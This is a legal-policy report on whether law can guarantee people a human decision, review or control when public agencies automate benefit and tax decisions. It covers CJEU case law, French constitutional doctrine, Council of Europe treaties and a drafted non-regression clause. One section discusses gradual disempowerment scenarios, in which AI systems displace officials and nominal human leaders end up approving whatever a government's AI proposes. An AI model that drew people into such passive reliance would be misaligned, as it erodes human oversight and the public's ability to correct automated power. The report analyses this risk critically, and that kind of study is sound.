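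A Belgian human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, brought the case. Belgium lets associations contest a statute in its Constitutional Court without first finding an affected person. According to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*, the Constitutional Court then sent ten questions to the CJEU. In a country without such a procedure, someone would have to find out that software had decided their case before they could sue.

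### From air passengers to tenants and taxpayers

The simplest argument for extending these rulings is that the CJEU required a human check because of the margin of error, and benefits software makes errors too. The court has also applied the Charter's data protection rules to tax. In *Puškár* (2017), it accepted that Slovak tax authorities could keep a list of people suspected of acting as company directors in name only, provided there were sufficient grounds to suspect each of them. It did not say that a person had to verify those grounds.

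A Dutch court has gone further on benefits, although it relied on the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the Charter. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the rules for SyRI, a system that linked records from many public bodies to identify people at risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. The court found that the rules breached the right to private life, mainly because people could not see or verify how the system worked. It left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, so the judgment would still be useful without that article. However, it supports requiring transparency more clearly than requiring human involvement.

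The argument against extending the surveillance rulings is that the CJEU was dealing with unusually serious interferences. The systems covered huge numbers of people with no known link to crime, and a match could expose someone to the police or the intelligence services. Article 52(1) also requires proportionality, and a human check is more useful when the software is often wrong. At the error rate for passenger data, an officer who reviews six matches clears at least five people. In the invented example of two benefit offices, 300 of 10,000 recommendations were wrong, so an official reviews about 33 files to find one mistake. A legislature could reasonably say that the money spent on those reviews would do more good elsewhere.

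How far the reasoning reaches therefore depends on the decision:

| Feature | Passenger match | Benefit fraud score | The tenant's withdrawal | Routine income tax assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the result | Unverified bookings and risk criteria | Patterns in other people's files | Employers' records and a fixed rule | The taxpayer's return and a fixed rule |
| Does it express a suspicion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
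| Can a later correction repair the harm? | Often not | Partly | Not if the tenant has lost the home | Usually |
| Case for a human check first | Settled | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

Fraud scores resemble the airline passenger data closely enough that a court would need a good reason to decide differently about them. The French family benefit offices run millions of automated checks on people with no known link to fraud, much as the airlines' data covers every passenger. But the CJEU might require only that someone examine the file before the office stops payment, which many offices already claim to do.

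The withdrawal of the tenant's payment is a harder case, because the program only does arithmetic. But the employer's record was never meant to show which month a wage was for, so using it that way has a margin of error in much the same way as the passenger records. If the tenant could lose their home without the payment, a check afterwards may come too late. The agency would reply that a quick review and an emergency payment protect the tenant just as well, and a court might agree.

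A taxpayer whose return the software accepts has almost no argument, and probably wouldn't want one.

### The ban on weakening the rule of law

The CJEU's only general non-regression rule comes from *Repubblika* (C-896/19), decided in April 2021. Repubblika is a Maltese association that challenged how Malta appointed its judges. The prime minister had a large say in appointments when the country joined the EU in 2004 and afterwards. The CJEU reasoned that states join the EU on the condition that they respect the values in Article 2 of the EU Treaty, so they may not later weaken their protection of those values. Malta won because a 2016 reform had made judges more independent by adding a committee to assess candidates.

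According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the ruling forbids any national rule, even a constitutional one, that reduces the protection of the rule of law, "in particular the guarantees of judicial independence". The words "in particular" imply that the rule of law covers more than judicial independence. A 2020 EU regulation, which allows the EU to withhold money from states that breach the rule of law, defines the term to include legal certainty and a ban on the arbitrary use of executive power.

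Suppose a member state required a caseworker to review each benefit withdrawal and then abolished that requirement. A tenant could argue that the state now exercises its power arbitrarily, since nobody considers whether the result makes sense. But a rule-of-law argument can just as easily favour the software. A program that applies one published rule to everyone is more predictable than a hundred caseworkers and leaves no room for favouritism. Caseworkers also follow instructions from the government, so they lack the independence that the court protected in *Repubblika*. A court would have to be bold to decide that removing them weakens the rule of law.

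An indirect argument is stronger. If a state replaced its caseworkers with a system that nobody can explain and stopped its courts from examining it, judges could no longer check whether the decisions were lawful. That would reduce judicial protection, which is at the centre of *Repubblika*. But the state could restore that protection by opening the system to the courts, without rehiring any caseworkers.

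It is also unclear which earlier law should serve as the reference level. For Malta, the CJEU used the law in force when the country joined the EU. Few countries that joined in 2004 would have had rules on AI in benefits offices, so a comparison with that date would protect very little. A comparison with the law just before each change would protect more, and the court's wording seems to allow it. Founding members such as France and Germany never went through accession, so only the second comparison makes sense for them.

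The rule in *Repubblika* also binds member states, but any repeal of Article 22 would come from the EU legislature. The CJEU has since narrowed this gap a little. In C-769/22, a case against Hungary, it held that the values in Article 2 also bind the EU institutions, which must "respect, maintain and promote" them, according to a note by the law firm Arendt (*C-769/22*). Before that judgment, lawyers had debated whether a court could apply Article 2 on its own, a question that *‘Concretised’, ‘Flanked’, or ‘Standalone’* discusses in detail. The duty to "maintain" these values sounds a little like non-regression, but it does not require the EU to keep every provision that serves the rule of law, and the EU could say that the remaining GDPR rights and the courts are enough.

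Schuler and Harvey (2025), in *A New Approach to Constitutional Crisis Prevention*, trace a duty to prevent regression in these values to *Repubblika*, and ask whether Article 2 also obliges states to take preventive action. If it did, a state might have to ensure in advance that courts can review automated decisions. That would help the tenant, but it wouldn't require the benefits office to have a person make the decision.

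### The French ratchet and what replaced it

France once had a constitutional rule that was closer to a ratchet. In January 1984, the Conseil constitutionnel reviewed a bill to repeal a 1968 statute on universities. It struck down the complete repeal because some of the statute's provisions protected the independence of academics, as the Constitution required, and the bill did not replace them with equivalent guarantees.

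In October 1984, the Constitutional Council applied a stricter rule to a statute on newspaper ownership. For a freedom as fundamental as that of the press, Parliament could regulate only to make the freedom more effective or to reconcile it with other constitutional rules and principles. Lawyers called this the *effet cliquet*, or ratchet effect, because a ratchet turns only one way. The rule still left Parliament some room to restrict the freedom, since it could usually find another constitutional principle to reconcile the freedom with.

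The Conseil constitutionnel changed its position in July 1986, when a new majority wanted to replace the newspaper statute. It ruled that Parliament may amend or repeal earlier laws at any time, as long as it does not deprive constitutional requirements of their legal guarantees. The court has used this formula ever since, so Parliament may lower protection but may not leave a constitutional right without any law to give it effect.

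To apply the formula to the 2018 conditions, the tenant has to identify a constitutional requirement and then show that the remaining law no longer gives effect to it. If Parliament abolished judicial review of automated decisions, the tenant could easily do both. If it abolished the duty to disclose how an algorithm works, the tenant could invoke the right of access to administrative documents, but Parliament could argue that the general law on access is sufficient.

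The administrative appeal that software alone may not decide would probably fail at the first step, because neither the 2018 nor the 2020 decision gives it independent constitutional support. Even the old ratchet might not have protected the appeal, because the court applied it only to certain fundamental freedoms, which did not include having a caseworker reconsider a benefit.

Higher law protects the ban on sensitive data a little better. The Conseil constitutionnel derives a right to private life from the 1789 Declaration and requires the state to have a proportionate reason of general interest for processing personal data. Parliament could therefore hardly drop every restriction on the use of health data in automated decisions. But it could replace the ban with something like the looser rule in Article 22(4) of the GDPR. This would lower protection considerably but would probably be constitutional.

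Parliament could also remove the conditions one at a time, defending each change by pointing to those that remain. The court can partly guard against this because, since 1985, it has been able to review a statute already in force when a new one amends it, adds to it or affects its scope. If Parliament repealed the duty of disclosure in 2027 and the administrative appeal in 2029, the court could consider the combined result in 2029, though it still might not identify the point at which too little protection remains.

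Who brings the challenge can also affect the result. Before a statute takes effect, sixty members of either house can refer it to the court on any constitutional ground, as the senators did in 2018. Afterwards, a party to a lawsuit can challenge it only for infringing a right or freedom that the Constitution guarantees, and only if one of the two highest courts refers the question. The best argument against self-learning algorithms rests on Article 21 of the Constitution, which does not give the tenant a right. If Parliament repealed that condition and nobody referred the repeal in time, the tenant would have to base the argument on something else, probably the right to an effective remedy.

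### Two treaties that are not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, has two treaties relevant to automated decisions. Such treaties could provide a safeguard outside EU law, including for countries that have left the EU. Neither treaty was in force as of early December 2026.

The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) modernises a 1981 data protection treaty, which is in force but contains no right concerning automated decisions. Article 9 of the new version gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The official commentary gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example. It adds that people should be able to show, before the authority uses their data, that the data may be inaccurate or that other factors matter.

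That would help the tenant, because the agency would receive an explanation about December's wages before the payments stopped. The wording requires the authority to consider people's views, but it does not expressly require a human to do so. A program that can read the tenant's letter might therefore satisfy it.

As with Article 22 of the GDPR, the right does not apply where a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards, and the treaty does not require these safeguards to involve a person. States may restrict the right further where this is necessary and proportionate for important economic and financial interests, which, according to the commentary, include tax collection. Article 13 allows states to offer more protection than the treaty does, and the commentary describes the treaty's principles as only a basis to build on. A state that has offered more protection may therefore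 reduce it to the treaty's level.

The treaty needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. On 15 May 2026, Moldova became the 34th state to ratify, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026), and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists no further ratifications as of late November. The ministers who adopted the text in 2018 called for it to take effect within three years of opening for signature. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have ratified it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's country list, seven EU members have signed but not ratified, including Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, so any four of the seven could bring it into force. The United Kingdom has not ratified it either, so the treaty placed no obligation on Parliament when Parliament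 dropped the requirement for an authorising law.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, gives individuals less protection. Its Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) gives the example of human oversight, including review by a person before or after the decision, so a review on request could be enough. The report leaves each state to judge which systems have a significant effect. The treaty also defines AI in much the same way as the EU's AI Act, so it probably would not cover the averaging program.

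According to the report, the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. States must keep the guarantees in existing international and domestic law available when they use AI. If a state repealed its domestic right to human review, the treaty might have nothing left to preserve. Many of the treaty's articles tell states to "adopt or maintain" measures. These words are not meant to freeze the laws a state has on the day it joins, although "maintain" could be read as forbidding repeal. The report explains them as flexibility, so that states with suitable laws need not pass new ones.

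The AI treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, according to the European law journal eucrim. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that the EU did so on the same day that Moldova ratified the data protection treaty. The organisation's list for November shows no further action on either treaty.

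The EU's ratification could eventually matter more than the slow start suggests, because treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states and rank above EU regulations. Once the AI treaty is in force, the CJEU could use it to interpret the AI Act or, in a clear case, to review an amendment to the Act. Neither treaty lets the tenant complain to an international court, though. A tenant in France could try to rely on them in a national court, because French law ranks treaties above statutes, but the judge would first have to find the provision precise enough to apply directly. The AI treaty's "effective procedural guarantees" are probably too vague for that, but the right in Article 9 of the data protection treaty might qualify once four more states have ratified that treaty.

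## Why guarantee a human decision if a machine decides better?

Higher law leaves legislatures mostly free to withdraw rights to a human decision, so a new guarantee would need its own justification. Accuracy can't be a lasting one, because software may come to make fewer mistakes than officials. The other reasons mostly support human review on request and human control of the rules that software applies, and they rarely require an official to make the initial decision in every case.

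### Huq's argument against the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for the right and finds none sufficient. Huq, an American law professor, writes about machine-learning systems that make many similar state decisions, for example on welfare or bail.

The first ground is accuracy. The law guarantees people a procedure with an acceptable error rate, not a correct decision in every case, and machines often have a lower error rate than humans. In one study Huq cites, a model could have cut the share of repeat offenders among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%.

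The second ground is the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person checked the result and found the error. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but thinks it matters more whether the system was flawed than whether it was wrong about Taylor. Criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty.

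Huq adds that human review can create new errors. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. In studies of tools that predict reoffending, professionals who overrode the tool made the predictions less accurate. However, these examples involve forecasts, and a professional making a forecast may have no better information than the tool, whereas a caseworker with the payslips does.

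Wealth or social class may also be better than the merits of a case at predicting who asks for a review. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, a plain-language version of the argument, gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved.

Whether this happens in a benefits office is an empirical question. In the invented example of 10,000 withdrawals, 300 of them wrong, suppose 500 tenants ask for a review, including 100 who lost the benefit by mistake. If reviewers correct 80 of those mistakes and wrongly restore the benefit to 40 of the other 400 tenants, total errors fall from 300 to 260. If they correct the same 80 but wrongly restore it to 100, total errors rise to 320.

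The second result may still be better than no review, because the number of wrong withdrawals falls from 300 to 220, and a wrong withdrawal can make someone lose their home. Huq objects that money paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need. His objection is a good one where the budget is fixed, but it is weaker where everyone who qualifies gets paid.

The third ground is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that designers build their reasons into a system before it runs, and that officials also rely on generalisations. The fourth ground is that automation gives large organisations more power. Huq shares this worry but doubts that individuals can correct the imbalance by each exercising a right.

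### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet its industry's usual standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the details to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports this approach and argues that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

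Such a right, like an audit, could get the late-wages mistake corrected for everyone, but only after somebody has found it. Tenants' complaints are an easy way to discover what the tests left out, and Huq concedes that individual reviews may help diagnose problems in a system.

Huq also argues that new reasons are irrelevant when only a fixed set of facts counts under the law. This is true for someone who earns €1,600 every month and asks for sympathy, but the tenant whose wages were paid late wants to correct one of the facts that count.

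Even Huq considers machine decisions unsuitable where nobody can define what the system should predict, or where a decision involves an ethical judgment. Huq wrote in 2020 that machines would not make such judgments effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models now give reasoned answers to moral questions, so reserving ethical judgments for humans needs a better defence than technical difficulty.

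### The people who wait

Slow human procedures also harm people. Langford notes in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that optimists expect automation to make public decisions more predictable and efficient, while critics fear arbitrariness and inequality. The optimists are probably right about consistency, since ten caseworkers may interpret "for the quarter" differently.

People can also reject a useful machine. According to Huq, in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning system for finding defective water pipes, under pressure from the community. The people who took over found defective pipes much less often, so some households presumably waited longer for new pipes.

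Waiting for officials to decide can do more harm than software's errors, even if the officials never make a mistake. Suppose 10,000 people apply for housing benefit and 9,000 of them are entitled to it. Software decides overnight but wrongly refuses 1% of those entitled, or 90 people, and each needs 26 weeks to get the refusal corrected. Together they go 2,340 weeks without the benefit. Officials who make no mistakes but take six weeks to decide each application would leave the 9,000 without it for a combined 54,000 weeks.

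The total understates the harm the software did, because someone who waits half a year is more likely to lose a home than someone who waits six weeks. Still, a difference of more than twenty to one is hard to dismiss.

The agency can let software grant applications and have officials examine only the proposed refusals, as Tahirí Moreno proposes. Officials would then read 1,090 files instead of 10,000. The time required is therefore a strong objection to a human decision in every case, but a weaker one to a human check on refusals.

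### Someone who could be in the tenant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, also expect the argument that people catch machines' mistakes to become less convincing as technology improves. They defend human decisions with a principle they call role-reversibility, which does not depend on accuracy. It holds that in a democracy, people who decide about others should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant could one day be on trial, so the verdict is a form of self-rule. By this standard, the legal system will not be ready for machine jurors until machines can also be defendants.

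A caseworker, unlike a program, could also lose a job and apply for housing benefit. But people may want this role-reversibility only because decision-makers who don't share their risks may be careless or self-serving. If other safeguards made a program careful and fair, it might not need to share those risks. A caseworker with a secure job may also find it hard to imagine needing the benefit.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) respond in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that no machine can show mercy, even in principle. Huq had already argued that mercy is a poor basis for a right, since nobody is entitled to it. A caseworker also has no power to show mercy when the statute ends the benefit above €1,500.

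The argument is therefore strongest where the law allows for mercy, as in a hardship clause. Under the plain limit, the argument applies better to the members of parliament who set it, since they too could lose their income and fall under the rule.

### Someone who answers for the decision

When an official ends a tenant's benefit, the tenant can ask the official why, and a superior can discipline the official for carelessness. Nobody can hold a computer program responsible in this way, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

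But an official's name on a decision doesn't prove that the official made it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) illustrates this with Ming China, where the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. One person could not deal with all the reports from the provinces, so a Grand Secretariat came to draft the replies, and its drafts became the default even though the emperor kept the formal authority.

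An official with a queue of AI-written decisions is in a similar position, because checking a draft properly can mean redoing the work. The official stays formally accountable, which allows the blame-shifting that Green warns about. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* makes a related criticism of Article 22.

It may be better to make somebody more senior answer for the software. A minister already answers for thousands of decisions by officials they have never met, and could explain why the program counts wages in the month they arrive. But the minister could not tell this tenant why nobody noticed December's wages unless someone had looked at the file. Answerability therefore requires someone responsible for the program and a reviewer who can reopen the case, though the reviewer need not have made the first decision.

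### A rule that misfires

A system's accuracy can only be measured against a target someone has chosen. Suppose the statute counts every payment a tenant receives as income. A parent dies, and the tenant gets €1,200 from an insurance policy to pay for the funeral. The program correctly adds the money to the tenant's wages and ends the tenant's benefit. An accuracy test would record no error, but a caseworker might see that parliament is unlikely to have intended this.

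Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. Ponce Solé's case for reserving discretion rests on a similar concern. Huq also accepts that a learning system must be given a fully specified goal, while human decision-makers can leave the law's aims open and let them develop.

The argument is weaker now that language models can read a tenant's letter about the funeral and point out the odd result, perhaps more reliably than a tired official. The official may also be unable to help because the statute is clear. Huq argues that the power to correct a rule need not belong to whoever decides individual cases.

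Someone still has to decide whether to change the rule. If parliament exempts funeral insurance, it has to find the money and consider whether to exempt other insurance payments too. Those are political choices, and a model that detects the problem has no mandate to make them. This is a reason to keep people in control of the rules and to make sure they have some way of hearing about awkward cases.

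### Being heard

Many people want a person to listen to them even if it doesn't change the result. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Huq discusses Tom Tyler's research, which links being heard by an official with obeying the law afterwards, but notes that later work has challenged the evidence.

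American law lets criminal defendants represent themselves even if they do no better that way. It seems to treat taking part as valuable in itself, but Huq interprets this right as part of a broader freedom to choose who represents you.

Huq's best objection is that a program may protect some people's dignity better than an official would. A hurried official may dislike the tenant, and the tenant has to reveal private problems to a stranger with power over the rent. People who receive benefits already face stigma, so some may find a program less humiliating. Huq adds that wanting a human to decide may be a habit the next generation won't share.

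Tenants probably differ on whether they want a person to handle their case, which is a good reason to make human review optional. Review on request lets tenants talk to a caseworker if they want to, or keep the matter private. Requiring an official to read every file would remove the private option. But the reviewer needs the power to change the outcome.

### Why states need officials

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed people to pay taxes, work, fight and staff the administration. Officials could refuse orders, so a government needed at least some cooperation from them to carry out its policies.

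If AI can do this work, the state depends less on people and has less reason to consider their interests. Human decisions may also come to seem inefficient. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and culture to reinforce this one, until people permanently lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power.

Suppose a government orders its housing agency to end the benefits of everyone who attended a protest. If hundreds of caseworkers have to carry out the order, some may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. With a program, a few technicians can end the benefits overnight. Better software doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse by giving the agency more reason to dismiss its caseworkers.

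Officials are an unreliable safeguard, however. They have often carried out unjust orders, and their ability to obstruct a bad government also lets them block a good one's lawful reforms. Still, an order that needs many people's cooperation is harder to carry out in secret.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which considers governments with very advanced AI, adds that people lose their skills as they delegate more, and eventually can no longer contest the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that a nominal right to take a task back from AI matters less than whether people could still do it. It suggests independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over.

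An individual right to a reviewer does not preserve that capacity. Suppose the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 1% of the people affected ask for a review. If each review takes three hours, two officials could handle them all, and the agency would fully respect the right. But if a court then prohibited the program, those two officials would need about 31 years to decide one year's cases by hand, at an hour per file.

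The agency could keep more capacity by having officials decide a random tenth of the files, which would take six or seven people. They could not replace the software, but they could train others. If the software is better, though, the tenants in that tenth would get worse decisions. The officials should therefore decide those files in parallel with the software, which would also give the agency the blind sample it needs to test accuracy. The agency should then review any file on which the two disagree.

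### Would people really lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, doubts that everyone would lose power if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, and considers it more likely that a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital would gain it. It also argues that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that society can respond to problems as they appear.

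A co-author of the paper replied in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who hold formal power may not keep real power. The United Kingdom still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it spends them. Similarly, a government's AI might serve the institution while the people nominally in charge approve whatever it proposes. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power through a subtle process, since one English king was executed and another was deposed.

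The outcome of this argument hardly matters for public administration. A government that no longer needs caseworkers is still dangerous to tenants if power ends up with a few people. The suggestion to wait is less convincing here, because an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't quickly replace their experience.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume each change strengthens the next and leave out conflict and organised resistance. Automation in public administration already faces some resistance. French organisations are suing over the family benefit fund's risk score, and a Dutch court struck down the rules for SyRI. But these challengers relied on courts and enforceable rights, which is also a reason to protect such rights.

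Kulveit and colleagues themselves think requirements for human oversight are probably only a stopgap. That seems right if the requirement is just that an official sign the machine's decision. Keeping staff who can run the procedure without AI is more useful but more expensive, and the expense becomes harder to defend each year the software works well.

### Which reasons support which right

The table shows how far each reason supports the three kinds of protection. Human control of the rules means people with legal authority approve the rules that software applies, and can change or suspend them.

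| Reason | Human first decision | Human review on request | Human control of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider could be in the person's place | Moderate, where the law allows mercy | Moderate, where the law allows mercy | Moderate, because legislators live under their own rules |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| A rule can misfire | Weak, unless the official may depart from it | Moderate | Strong |
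| Being heard has value in itself | Weak, unless the hearing must come first | Strong | None |
| The state should depend on people's cooperation | Moderate, because it keeps officials in post | Weak | Strong, if staff could still take over |

A guarantee that a human will make the first decision has the narrowest support. The case for it is strongest where the law leaves a real choice, especially one that involves mercy, and it is also good where a wrong decision would do harm that a later review could not repair. But if the agency keeps paying a tenant's rent until a caseworker has finished the review, most tenants get the same protection without an official reading every file.

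Review on request protects a tenant against a mistake and gives them somebody to talk to. It does little about a bad rule that affects everyone, so humans also need to control the rules. Neither right guarantees that an administration keeps enough trained people to work without its software. That requires a separate duty on the state, with staffing and practice that a court or auditor can check, because a single tenant would rarely notice that the capacity had gone.

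## What would a non-regression clause have to say?

A non-regression clause would have to state which human decision rights it protects, which earlier level of protection is the baseline, and when a government may go below it. It would also have to cover what agencies do in practice, because an agency can remove most of a review without a change in the law. Nobody appears to have proposed such a clause for automated public decisions, though a few proposals come close.

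### Proposals that come close

The nearest official wording to a non-regression clause is in the European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2022). Recital 3 states that the digital transformation "should not entail the regression of rights". The next sentence states that what is illegal offline is illegal online, so the recital seems to concern applying existing rights on the internet rather than stopping legislatures from repealing them. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (Araujo, Carmo and colleagues, 2025) cites the recital but describes the declaration as primarily declaratory, so a tenant could not win a case with it.

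Some lawyers compare the automated procedure with the human one. In a passage that Tahirí Moreno quotes, the Spanish scholar Boix Palop argues that people must keep all their rights when an authority acts by algorithm, and that more efficient tools should not by themselves shift the balance between people's legal protection and the state's power. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) similarly require an automated system to comply with the laws that apply to an equivalent non-automated one. Such a rule would stop the housing agency from skipping a hearing just because software decides, but parliament could still abolish the hearing for everyone.

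The most concrete attempt to write human decisions into a constitution was in the Swiss canton of Zurich. A popular initiative submitted in August 2024 asked for several digital rights, including the right not to be judged by a machine. The cantonal government objected that the demands were too absolute to implement and would force the administration to maintain a costly parallel structure. According to the Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden* (2025), a parliamentary committee also found the initiative too absolute, but voted 8 to 7 for a softer alternative. Under that text, a natural person would "as a rule" make decisions that restrict constitutional rights.

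Zürich voters rejected both the initiative and parliament's counter-proposal on 30 November 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). Because each text bundled several rights, it is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of having humans make decisions. Another canton, Neuchâtel, did adopt a right to digital integrity. The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024) mentions data misuse, online security and the right to be forgotten, but not decisions made by humans.

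The Greek government wants the constitution to require that AI serve human society, according to AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026). A commentary in the newspaper To Vima argued that a constitution has to constrain authority, not just mention AI. The proposed wording is too weak to do that, since an agency could claim that withdrawing benefits overnight serves society by saving money.

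On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The announcement is about frontier models that might improve themselves and doesn't mention decisions on benefits or visas. None of the guardrails would have stopped the UK from dropping its requirement for an authorising law, as it had done nine months earlier.

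Other fields have non-regression clauses. Since 2016, France's environmental code has required that environmental protection only ever improve, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. The EU-UK trade agreement forbids either side to lower its labour standards below their level at the end of 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment. This includes failing to enforce them, a provision worth copying in a clause on automated decisions.

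### An illustrative clause

The text below is this report's own illustration, and nobody has put it forward as a draft.

1. *Rights.* People affected by an individual administrative decision keep the rights the law gives them to have a human decide, step in or review the outcome, and to be told how the authority used software.
2. *Reference level.* The reference level is the highest protection that the law has granted, or that authorities have normally delivered, since this clause took effect. Rights that the legislature has enacted but not yet brought into force count too.
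3. *Comparison.* No law, regulation or practice may lower the protection of any one of these rights.
4. *Exception.* A legislature may replace a human first decision with an automated one if independent tests show that fewer people will suffer wrongful decisions and that no identifiable group will be worse off. Everyone affected must still be able to obtain a timely review by a human. The permission lapses after three years unless new tests support it.
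5. *Proof.* Whoever proposes a change must publish evidence, before it takes effect, that it complies with this clause.
6. *Access to court.* Any person affected, and any association that defends such people, may ask a court to suspend or annul the change.

### Rights, reference level and comparison

A narrower clause could protect only human review on request. This would be much cheaper, because agencies could automate any first decision as long as they kept enough reviewers. But the tenant would have no guarantee of reaching a person before the payments stop, and might never learn that software was involved. Protecting all four rights fixes both problems, but it also preserves some human work that nobody needs, such as signing every speeding fine where a statute happens to require an official's signature.

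Either version also has to cover definitions. An earlier British bill would have let a minister declare that a type of decision had no "similarly significant effect". The safeguards would have stayed in the statute but no longer applied to those decisions. The Law Gazette warned that these could include using algorithms to exclude people from benefits.

The easiest reference level to apply would be the law as it stood on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2027, because anyone can look it up. But a fixed date would not protect anything that legislatures add later. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Ljungholm, 2026) finds structural gaps in both Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act. If the EU filled those gaps after the fixed date, it could still reopen them later.

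The illustrative clause measures regression from the highest level of protection reached, so improvements become permanent. That may discourage governments from making any. An agency that tries offering every tenant a phone call with a caseworker could have to keep doing so permanently. The clause could exempt trials with an announced end date, but ministers would then have a reason to call every new right a trial. Counting rights that are not yet in force has a similar drawback, although it would have made the EU justify postponing the AI Act's oversight duties.

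The clause could instead compare the overall level of protection, as Article 6(8) of the AI Act does when the Commission changes the exemption for minor tasks. A legislature could then provide better explanations in exchange for fewer human reviews. Some of these trades would be sensible, but reviews and explanations have no common unit, so a court would mostly have to accept the government's view. Comparing each right separately gives a court something definite to check, but it also blocks trades that most tenants would welcome, which is the main reason the clause needs an exception.

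### Exceptions, proof and access to court

An exception for any "overriding public interest" would let a government respond to emergencies. If a recession brought in 300,000 applications in a month, an agency could automate without waiting for test results. But saving money is also a public interest, so a government could use the exception to justify automation in every budget. The illustrative clause instead has a closed list of conditions, which would make it slow in an emergency. Parliament could reduce the delay by letting software grant applications freely and applying the clause only to refusals and withdrawals.

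Making the government prove its case delays even harmless reforms, and agencies would probably hire consultants to write long assessments. Requiring the tenant to provide the proof is cheaper for the state but would make the clause nearly useless, because the agency holds the data. French claimants have already lost cases because they could not prove that an authority had used an algorithm.

If only people affected by a change could sue, courts would have fewer cases and each would concern a real loss. Spanish law already requires an authority to name the body responsible for an automated decision, and Tahirí Moreno infers from this that people have a right to contest any unfavourable decision made without a human. A tenant who wins such an appeal gets the benefit back, but the new procedure continues for everyone else. Associations are better placed to notice and challenge the procedure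 itself, but they may have other interests. A staff union, for example, could use the clause to protect its members' jobs when the software would serve tenants better.

### When the agency cuts its reviewers

Suppose the housing agency receives 10,000 contested cases a year and has 10 reviewers who each work 1,600 hours, which allows 96 minutes per case. A few years later it has 2 reviewers and 16,000 contested cases, which allows 12 minutes per case, even though tenants' legal right to a review has not changed.

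A clause that compared only legal texts would miss a drop in the time spent on each review. The illustrative clause covers practice, so a court could examine such a drop, but someone would have to discover it first. Each tenant sees only one review and can't tell how long the previous year's reviews took. The agency would therefore have to publish its reviewer hours and case numbers every year, and an association would have to read them.

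The court would then have to decide whether 12 minutes of review per case is worse than 96. It probably is, but better software might lay out the wage records so clearly that a reviewer needs less time. It would be fairer to use a drop in review time to trigger a test. If the time per case fell by more than, say, a quarter, the agency would have to give its reviewers test files with known mistakes, and the change would count as a regression only if they caught fewer mistakes than before.

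The agency is also not equally to blame for both changes. The staff cut alone would have reduced the time per case to about 19 minutes, and the additional cases alone to 60. The extra 6,000 tenants may have contested their decisions because the program had become worse, or because the agency had started to explain their rights properly. A clause that punished the agency for every lost minute would give it a reason to stop explaining those rights.

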